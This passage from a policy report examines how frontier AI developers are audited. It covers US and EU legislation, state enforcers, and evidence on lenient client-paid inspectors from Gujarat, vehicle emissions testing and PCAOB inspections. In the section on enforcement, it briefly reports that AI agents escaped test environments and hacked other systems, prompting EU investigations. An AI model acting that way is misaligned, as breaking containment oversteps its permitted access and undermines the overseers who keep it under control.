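The code of practice adds a private check. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The companies report on these models' risks to the Commission's AI Office. The outside evaluators test the model but do not check whether the company complies with its framework. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second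 exception could matter a good deal because so few organisations do this work.

### Federal proposals

American frontier developers may have to hire outside auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given them until December 31, 2026 to do so. This deadline is less durable than a statute because a later administration can drop it without a vote in Congress.

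Congress is considering three serious proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to private parties.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, divided the work between two kinds of private verifier. A large developer would have hired a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. For a very large developer, a federally licensed IVO would also have assessed whether the framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, which a compliance audit does not cover.

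The July text defined "good enough" as risk mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have had to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against risks such as a small chance of a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer could look for the one with the higher estimate of the benefits. A compliance audit covers a narrower question but gives the developer less room to choose a verifier for a favourable answer.

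The licensing rules gave IVOs a strong incentive to report honestly. The regulator would have had to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified failed to reach the required level of safety, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that kept quiet to please a client would therefore have risked its whole business. Applicants would also have had to show that they were independent of the AI industry and report where their money came from. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive certain reports and referrals, so federal verification might have supplied evidence for state enforcement.

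The bill classed a developer as large if, over three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in computing costs would have needed an audit under this bill, but it falls below the Illinois threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. The spending test seems better than the revenue test because a model can be dangerous before it is profitable.

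The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the bill, explained that the July text would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. The regulator would not depend on finding violations after release, but it would still need reliable information about the model.

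The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on the company to rehire them, so they would have less reason to soften their findings than an auditor the company pays. They might still grow close to the people they work with every day, a risk also faced by bank supervisors who work inside large banks.

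Government-run assessment may be practical because there are so few frontier developers. In comments on a blueprint for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number at about five and suggested that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. Officials running an accreditation scheme have to write criteria, examine applicants and investigate complaints whether they oversee five audits or five hundred. With five developers, the state might need nearly as many experts to supervise the verifiers as to do the verification itself.

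However, the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts, and private verifiers could spread their costs over clients in several countries. The number of audits would also grow if legislators extended the audit requirement to smaller companies. The case for private verifiers is therefore stronger if the requirement is broad than if it covers only a handful of companies.

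### The enforcers

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency estimated the cost of overseeing auditors alone at $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version of that bill. The figure is only a rough guide, because the final law differs and covers audits of many AI systems besides frontier models. It still suggests that the state faces substantial costs even when it delegates inspections to private firms.

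That agency houses the SB 53 consortium that is planning a public computing cluster, and it now also has to set the criteria and procedures for IVOs by 2028 and open the register of auditors by 2029. Registration fees will help pay for the register once the Legislature appropriates the money. SB 813 neither appropriates money nor authorizes fees on IVOs, although an earlier version would have let the planned commission charge them. The Attorney General is responsible for suing developers that break their frameworks, and the agency has no part in those suits. SB 813 does not require IVOs to tell the Attorney General what they find.

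Illinois has more secure funding because it charges large developers fees, which also cover any deficit from earlier years. Its emergency management agency will need the money to process disclosure statements starting in 2027, reports of safety incidents, and summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The agency must also process audit reports from 2028 and publish its own annual report from 2029.

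The fee goes to the agency, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework. Penalties go into a fund connected with the Attorney General's office, but only after a successful case. Illinois's funding for reading reports is therefore more secure than its funding for acting on them. The act also gives the agency no express power to write standards for auditors. If the first audits were superficial, the agency could recommend a change in the law but couldn't order better audits.

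On paper, New York has the strongest state enforcer. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Fees on developers fund the office, which can issue regulations, enforce the RAISE Act and publish an annual report on AI safety. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the amendments establishing the office became law on March 27, 2026. The office can strengthen a case for penalties, but the Attorney General decides whether to file it.

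New York therefore has an office that could supervise verifiers but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require this, but it has no comparable office. Passing S10373 would add the requirement in New York. That would probably improve enforcement more than adding it in a state without a specialised regulator, because the office's staff could set the terms of the audit, read the full report and help the Attorney General use it.

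At the federal level, much depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would make CAISI responsible for a check before release. The institute warned that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. With too few testers, a mandatory check would either delay safe models or let dangerous ones through after a cursory look. The institute also thought that liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching the other duties, but that the blueprint stated it only as a principle.

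The European Commission has broader powers than any of the American states. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines that rise with a company's worldwide turnover. It can do this without persuading a separate attorney general to act, which is one point where an American case can stall.

### Enforcement so far

The early cases began without mandatory audits. In February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that follows AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53. Because SB 53 requires no audit, state officials had no right under it to an independent report to check the claim against.

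California's Attorney General has also subpoenaed OpenAI and, in November 2026, sued it. The lawsuit shows that the office is willing to take a leading developer to court. It is weaker evidence of how likely a developer is to be penalized for breaking its safety framework, because one case can't show how often the office would act on an auditor's finding. No California frontier AI law required OpenAI to hire an auditor, so a mandatory audit can't have prompted the case.

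Anthropic and OpenAI themselves disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 cited by Reuters. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies earlier how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could know what happened and still be unable to punish it.

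When regulators rely on such disclosures, a company that expects an investigation after every candid report has a reason to write vaguer reports, or to decide that fewer incidents are serious enough to disclose. An auditor with access to the incident logs could reduce that temptation, because the company would expect the incidents to come out anyway. This works only if the audit covers incidents and the regulator receives the findings. It is uncertain whether the Illinois audit covers incidents, and the state's redacted copy may omit the findings.

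## When the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to play down what it finds. Nobody has measured how much this lowers *r*, the chance of a truthful report, in audits of frontier developers. But factories and car owners have hired their own inspectors for decades, and economists have studied how those inspectors behave, in one case by changing the rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories.

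### How choice and payment lower *r*

An auditor that has found a skipped round of tests may lose the client if it reports a material deviation. If it plays the matter down, it probably keeps the client but risks exposure, perhaps by a whistleblower. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from this client in future years, and h the chance that a truthful report costs it the client. Let L be what the auditor would lose if its false report came to light, and q the chance of that happening. An auditor that cares only about profit reports truthfully when

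q × L ≥ h × V.

If V is $3 million and h is 40%, a truthful report costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If being exposed for a false report would cost $10 million, the chance of exposure has to be at least 12% to keep the auditor honest. The auditor has this incentive to misreport even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. The Illinois ban on result-dependent fees doesn't change the calculation, because V comes from future contracts.

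Clients are less likely to return to an inspector who fails them. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that in California, where private garages test cars' exhaust emissions, drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

Before the audit starts, a developer could also ask several auditors how they would treat a late test and hire the one with the most relaxed answer. This practice, called auditor shopping, can lower *r* even if no auditor lies, because honest auditors differ in what they consider material and a client that picks among them will tend to hire a lenient one.

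Auditors who know that clients shop around have a reason to become known for leniency, because a client that only needs a clean report has little use for a careful auditor. Hubbard found that demand for a garage depended on the share of all its customers' cars that it failed, so a strict garage could lose drivers whose cars it had never tested.

Shopping for auditors also pushes down prices. If auditor and client both know what the report will say, the auditor can skip most of the work and charge less than an honest one. This seems to have happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire private environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. Visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing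 the samples in a laboratory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who did this work at the going price would lose money. Low prices therefore reduce *d* as well as *r*, because auditors who skip the sampling miss violations it would have revealed.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control pollution. The rules were in some ways stricter than those in Illinois. The state's pollution regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

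Even so, nobody trusted the system. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them. In terms of the four links, a low *r* had lowered *s*, because officials had little reason to act on reports they didn't believe.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, and had them follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

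Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings would be checked. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

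Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for fine particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor inventing a number would probably choose one in that range, low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

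Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned and paid them. The same firms reported much more truthfully under different incentives, so a shortage of honest auditors was not the old system's main problem.

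The results also give a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors found and reported to the regulator. Under the old rules, about 44% of back-check readings broke the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% as over it, so they found and reported about 35% of violations. Under the new rules, they found and reported about 86%. These percentages correspond to the product *d* × *r*, because the data can't separate auditors who hid a bad reading from auditors who never took one. If nothing else in the chain changed, the smallest penalty that deters violations would fall by almost 60% with an increase of that size.

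The plants under the new rules polluted less in response. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

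The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's habits explain this well. When its inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. In the year before the experiment, it cut off power to about one in ten of the study's plants. So *s* was already high for extreme violations and low for slight ones, and more truthful reports changed behavior only where punishment was likely to follow. A state that has never punished a developer over an audit report shouldn't expect the same response.

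Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package because they had too few plants to test each separately, so a legislature that copied only one change could not predict the result from their study. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. There is some evidence that accuracy pay added to the effect, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped just as that pay began. But the researchers introduced it at all those plants at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 may have contributed.

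The package also did not change how many plants filed audits. In both groups, about three plants in ten filed none in a given year, although the regulator could close a plant for this, and the dirtiest plants appear to have been more likely not to file. A state overseeing a handful of well-known AI developers would notice a missing report much more easily.

A bigger difference is that some questions in an AI audit are partly matters of opinion. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days and compare the two numbers, and it could also recount the dates in a developer's test logs. But two competent, honest auditors might disagree about whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

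### Competition for lenient inspectors

There is far more data on private vehicle inspection than on any other client-paid audit. The driver chooses the garage, pays the fee and wants the car to pass. If a car that pollutes too much passes, its exhaust mainly harms other people. Similarly, most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no say in who audits the developer.

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, studied individual inspections in California and found that drivers could generally give garages and their inspectors an incentive to help cars pass. State officials failed cars more than twice as often as private firms did.

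Stricter standards don't prevent lenient inspections if inspectors have enough discretion. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) found that when one state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Repairs couldn't explain such a sudden improvement. A legislature that demands more of safety frameworks may likewise get less than it expects if developers can still choose a lenient auditor.

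*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State to see whether competition makes garages more lenient. The state fixed the price of a test, so a garage couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but it could by passing their cars. It had good reason to, because a regular customer might spend over $2,000 a year on service and repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

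Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Over four years, local competition accounted for about 39,000 extra passes.

Garages choose where to open, so the researchers don't consider this conclusive proof that competition caused the leniency, but several findings support that explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police departments and electric utilities, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often, or for newer cars, whose tests were harder to manipulate. Garages in their first year responded to competition at least three times as strongly as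 established ones. They had few regular customers and, because prices were fixed, few ways besides leniency to attract more.

The evidence from Chile is stronger, because the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each local market. About half of these markets had a single firm. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same vehicles and firms before and after the government let in a competitor.

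A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing car-testing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the rate rose by about 5 points from an average of 90%, so firms rejected about half as many dirty cars as before. The increase began at least six months before the competitor opened, which suggests that firms were already building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20%.

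The largest jump came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This may explain why the effects in the United States, where most garages already had plenty of competitors, look so small. Hubbard's estimate for California was only 1.8 percentage points.

Firms in these markets would all be better off if they stayed honest, because they share the same customers either way and misreporting puts their licences at risk. A simplified version of the model in Barahona and colleagues shows why they become lenient anyway. Two stations charge $100 per test and split 100 customers evenly, so each earns $5,000. If one starts passing every car, it attracts 70 customers, while the other 30 prefer the shorter queue at the honest station. Suppose the risk of punishment costs a lenient station $20 per car on average. The lenient station then earns 70 × $80 = $5,600. The honest station's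 income drops to $3,000, but it can earn 50 × $80 = $4,000 by becoming lenient too. Both stations then earn $4,000, which is $1,000 less than when both were honest.

If the expected punishment rises to $35 per car, neither station gains by turning lenient first, since 70 × $65 is only $4,550. But a station with a lenient competitor still earns more by copying it ($3,250 instead of $3,000). The same rules can therefore keep both stations honest or leave both lenient, depending on how they started. The expected punishment must exceed $40 per car for honesty to earn more whatever the competitor does. This suggests that a regulator needs a smaller threat to prevent leniency than to stop it once it has spread.

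Officials in Chile visited each station about once a week, but they couldn't directly see whether staff had manipulated a test. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by public tender, or assigning drivers to stations. They estimate that emissions from vehicles in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with one firm per market.

### Who pays and who inspects

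In Gujarat and in the vehicle markets, the client chose the inspector and paid the fee. Factory audits give some idea of how much payment alone matters. Clothing, toy and electronics brands commonly require their suppliers to meet standards on matters such as child labor, wages and fire safety, and hire private auditors to check. The brand usually decides whether to have an audit and whether it or the supplier pays.

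*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. It compares audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories don't affect the result. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5).

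The 8% difference is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, perhaps because the supplier usually paid without a free choice of auditor. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Duflo and colleagues could check whether auditors' readings were accurate, while Short and colleagues saw only what auditors reported. If auditors overlooked many violations no matter who paid, this difference would not show it.

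The people on the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers, or they may have rechecked the problems they already knew and missed new ones. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven additional courses that their best-trained member had taken. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. The researchers had expected this partly because other studies found women more likely to apply rules strictly, and partly because the mostly female workforce seemed to talk more openly to women.

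For a frontier developer, these results suggest that changing the audit firm every few years may matter less than changing the people the firm sends. The drawback is that a new team would have to learn how the developer trains and tests its models before it could notice what was missing.

### When client-paid audits can work

An audit report is worth paying for only if someone believes it. If a brand refuses to buy from factories that use lax auditors, a factory gains nothing by hiring one, and it may pay more for an auditor the brand trusts. The report's readers then discipline the auditor, even though the client still pays. They make L large in the earlier condition, because an auditor that loses their trust also loses its clients. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues saw signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

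Brands have reasons to want accurate audits of their suppliers. When the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 factory workers, most of the criticism fell on the retailers that bought from the factories inside. But brands that want accurate audits don't always get them. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of people, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

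Demanding readers may make credit rating agencies less lenient, but they don't eliminate leniency. Credit ratings should be a favourable case for accurate ratings, because a few agencies dominate the market and investors lose money when a rating is too generous. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

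Readers can discipline an auditor only if a false report hurts them and they eventually find out that it was false. Both conditions seem hard to meet for catastrophic risks from AI. A business that buys access to a model cares whether it works, but if the model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be other people. And because catastrophes are rare, a careless auditor could look as good as a careful one for many years. Investors and insurers have more money at stake, though they would have to read the audits closely enough to tell careful work from careless work. The Illinois Attorney General has a clear interest in accurate reports but normally sees a redacted version.

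A lenient audit might do less harm on the parts of a framework that protect the developer itself, such as security, than on the risks that developers mostly impose on others. A company that fears the theft of its unreleased models wants to know about holes in its security, just as drivers want to know if their brakes are failing. In Chile, stations became more lenient on safety checks as well as emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents, possibly because drivers noticed the faults and repaired them later, or drove more carefully in the meantime.

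### With about five possible clients

The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are about five frontier developers, which would make this market very different from vehicle inspection. A garage loses little income when one driver goes elsewhere, but a verifier that works only on frontier AI could lose a fifth of its income with one client, or all of it if it has only one.

The earlier condition implies that a verifier serving the whole industry has more reason to be honest than one that depends on a single company. If a verifier has one client, worth V in future profit, and would lose that client if a false report were exposed, then L equals V and the verifier reports truthfully only if q is at least as large as h. With h at 40%, the chance of exposure must be at least 40%. If the verifier instead serves all five developers and would lose them all, L is 5V and a chance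 of 8% is enough.

News also spreads quickly among five companies, especially when developers have to publish summaries of their audits. Suppose that after a harsh report on one developer, each of the other four becomes 10% more likely to leave. The expected loss from an honest report then doubles from 0.4V to 0.8V, and the necessary chance of exposure rises to 16%. The calculation also assumes that exposure drives clients away. Developers who like a lenient verifier might stay with it unless the state bars it from further audits or their customers stop accepting its reports.

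A large accounting firm earns most of its income from other clients, so one developer's audit fee matters little to it, while a scandal could damage its entire business. But it may also hope to sell the developer tax advice or consulting, which makes the client worth more to it than the audit fee alone. A small specialist organisation is less likely to have other services to sell, but it has far less other income if it loses the client.

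Five clients can support only a few verifiers, so developers will have little choice, and none if only one verifier is qualified. In Chile, leniency rose most sharply when the first competitor entered, which suggests that officials should think carefully before encouraging a second verifier to enter. In New York, new garages responded most to competition, which is a further concern because nearly every organisation that audits frontier developers is new to the work.

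But a single verifier has serious drawbacks. Chile's government sets prices through public tenders and can revoke a firm's right to operate, whereas Illinois can do neither. An unregulated monopoly could charge whatever it liked, and if its staff overlooked a type of danger, they would overlook it at every developer. It would still face some pressure to be lenient, because if five rich companies found it too strict, they could encourage an accounting firm or a start-up to enter the market. It is also unclear how far evidence from routine car tests applies to audits that take specialists weeks or months and cost enough for a company's directors to notice.

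Developers may also find it expensive to change verifiers. A new one has to learn how the company stores its test results, who approves releases and which models it uses internally. This gives the current verifier some protection, since a developer will put up with some criticism to avoid starting again. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest that in such cases an assignment should last longer than a year. But a long assignment brings the same people back, and returning auditors reported fewer violations in the factory data.

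With so few clients, leniency is also much harder to prove. Bennett and colleagues could detect a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point because they had 28 million tests. Five developers will produce about five reports a year. If four of those reports mention no material deviation, the developers may have followed their frameworks, or the auditors may have been lenient. Nobody could determine which by statistical methods, so someone would have to re-examine individual audits.

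A public body could take the choice of verifier away from developers even in a small market. It could assign verifiers to five developers as easily as the researchers assigned auditors to 233 plants, and pay each verifier a fixed fee from a common fund. During the assignment, a verifier could not lose its client over a harsh report, so h would be close to zero. No American state has yet done this for frontier AI.

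## Ways to keep private verifiers honest

A verifier that the state assigns and pays has no client to please, but it could still save money by doing little work and inventing the results. A verifier that the developer chooses could do the same, and it also has a reason to please the developer. In either case, honest reporting has to be more profitable for the verifier than false reporting.

### What a verifier has to lose

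A false report is more likely to come to light if a second team repeats part of the verifier's work. Let *b* be the chance of such a back-check on a given report, and *k* the chance that the back-check exposes the report if it is false. *B* is what the verifier earns by being lenient, including the business it keeps and the work it skips. *V* stood for the value of one client in the earlier condition, but from here on it means everything the verifier loses on exposure. A lenient verifier gains *B* for certain and loses *V* with probability *b* × *k*, so a verifier that cares only about profit is honest when

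*b* × *k* × *V* ≥ *B*, or equivalently *V* ≥ *B* / (*b* × *k*).

Suppose a verifier earns $5 million by being lenient, inspectors back-check one report in five (*b* = 0.2), and they expose half of the false reports they check (*k* = 0.5). A false report then has a 10% chance of exposure, so the verifier must stand to lose at least $50 million if exposed.

A small specialist firm may not have that much to lose. If it makes a steady profit of $2 million a year and its owners expect a 10% return, the business is worth about $20 million. Even if exposure were certain to ruin the firm, that would not keep it honest unless the chance of exposure rose from 10% to 25%, for example by back-checking half of all reports.

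But a firm that small might not earn $5 million from leniency, because pleasing one client is worth less to it. As in the earlier condition, the number of clients then matters more than the size of the firm. With a 40% chance of losing a client over a harsh report and a 10% chance of exposure, a verifier needs at least four equal clients for leniency not to pay. A $5 million gain is realistic if a developer offers more than audit fees, such as a consulting contract, which a developer in a hurry to release a model can easily afford.

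*V* also depends on the future of the business. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop held by a non-profit that promotes private verification. It reports that the market has not yet appeared at scale, that demand is weak, and that venture capitalists hesitate to invest. A firm that doubts it will exist in three years has little reason to protect its name. But Fathom believes that evaluating AI could become an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a start-up that shares this belief has a great deal to lose from a scandal.

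### Reducing what leniency earns

If a regulator assigns the verifiers, they no longer lose the client by writing a harsh report. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million gain came from keeping the client and $1 million from skipping work. Assignment then reduces the required loss from $50 million to $10 million, which even the small specialist could meet.

Assigning verifiers gives the regulator some power over the results. A verifier that wants more assignments may try to please officials, who may want a favoured company to pass or a disfavoured one to fail. Choosing the verifier at random from a list of qualified firms, as in the Gujarat experiment, removes most of that power. The regulator could still let a developer object to a firm for stated reasons, such as that its staff recently worked for a competitor, without letting the developer pick the replacement.

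Assigned verifiers also need income that the developer cannot withhold, and the usual solution is a common fund. In American financial auditing, such a fund pays for inspecting the auditors, though not for the audits themselves. Listed companies and brokers must pay a levy to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, and no company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) gives the levy as $306.0 million, out of a total budget of $362.1 million.

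Pooled funding protects inspectors from the companies but not from the government that controls the fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the board's budget, cut spending in that same budget by 9.4% from the year before. A flat fee also pays a careless verifier as much as a careful one, so someone still has to check the quality of the work. Illinois already bills large developers for its agency's costs and could add audit costs to the same bill.

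Rotation limits how long a verifier may serve the same developer, which reduces *B* by making each client less valuable. Suppose a client brings in $1 million of profit a year. If the verifier could keep the client indefinitely, future profits would be worth about $10 million today at a 10% return. Under a three-year limit, they are worth about $1.7 million when the verifier writes its first report and nothing when it writes its third. But two or three qualified verifiers would take turns, and each could expect to get the same client again. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors there were inventing readings, so rotation is probably not enough on its own.

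### Back-checks in financial auditing

American audit firms reviewed each other's work until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after several large accounting scandals. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the arrangement resembles the Illinois audit, but with a strong inspector checking the auditors.

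Investors seem to have trusted company accounts more once the inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reasoned that the more investors believe a company's reported profits, the more its share price should move when those profits differ from analysts' forecasts. They measured share prices over the three days around each profit announcement. After the board began inspecting the large audit firms, the share-price response to a surprise of a given size rose by almost 20% relative to that of foreign companies whose auditors the board had not yet inspected.

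The same law included other accounting reforms, which might have caused the increase. Gipper and colleagues therefore also looked at clients of small audit firms, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. They found an increase there too, at times that rarely coincided with the other reforms. But share prices reflect what investors believe about audits, and investors can be wrong. Two of the three researchers had held advisory or research posts at the board.

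Some foreign governments barred the board from inspecting their auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares these auditors with auditors the board could inspect. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups before the inspection regime began.

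More warnings are an improvement only if they are accurate. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls after inspectors criticised the auditors' work, and that these clients generally did have weak controls. In terms of the developer's calculation, inspections raised *d* × *r* without an obvious rise in false accusations. Audit fees also rose, as they would if auditors were doing more work.

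The Gujarat experiment assigned its new rules at random, but none of these studies assigned inspections that way. Still, they reach similar results using different comparisons, and *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the weight of the evidence favours inspections. The evidence that back-checks improve the work of client-paid auditors is therefore fairly good, at least for boards with budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars.

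A back-check loses much of its effect if the auditor can predict it. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, studied the inspections that audit firms carry out on their own staff. Partners could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits would be chosen, and their teams concentrated their effort on the audit they expected to be inspected. For the other audits, *b* was effectively close to zero. With about five frontier developers, a fixed yearly rotation would be even easier to predict. The state could instead wait until all the reports were in and then recheck a few randomly chosen findings from each.

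*k* depends on what inspectors look for. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, points out that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. Inspectors far more often find that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion was right. An AI law that punished verifiers only for wrong conclusions would make *k* very low. Punishing them for inadequate evidence would make exposure much more likely, and would also catch verifiers that had guessed correctly.

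Regular inspections still do not guarantee good audits. The board found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The inspectors may also become lenient. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

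George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and required large staff cuts. An audit firm can challenge a draft report before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret. Kramer admits that his suspicion is speculative, but the public can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. A state that back-checked AI verifiers in secret would leave the same doubt. Publishing every change to a draft finding, with the reason for it, would help guard against this and take little work.

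### Losing the licence

Withdrawing a verifier's licence takes away all its future business, so it makes *V* as large as the value of the whole firm. The New York bill and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both provide for some version of this penalty.

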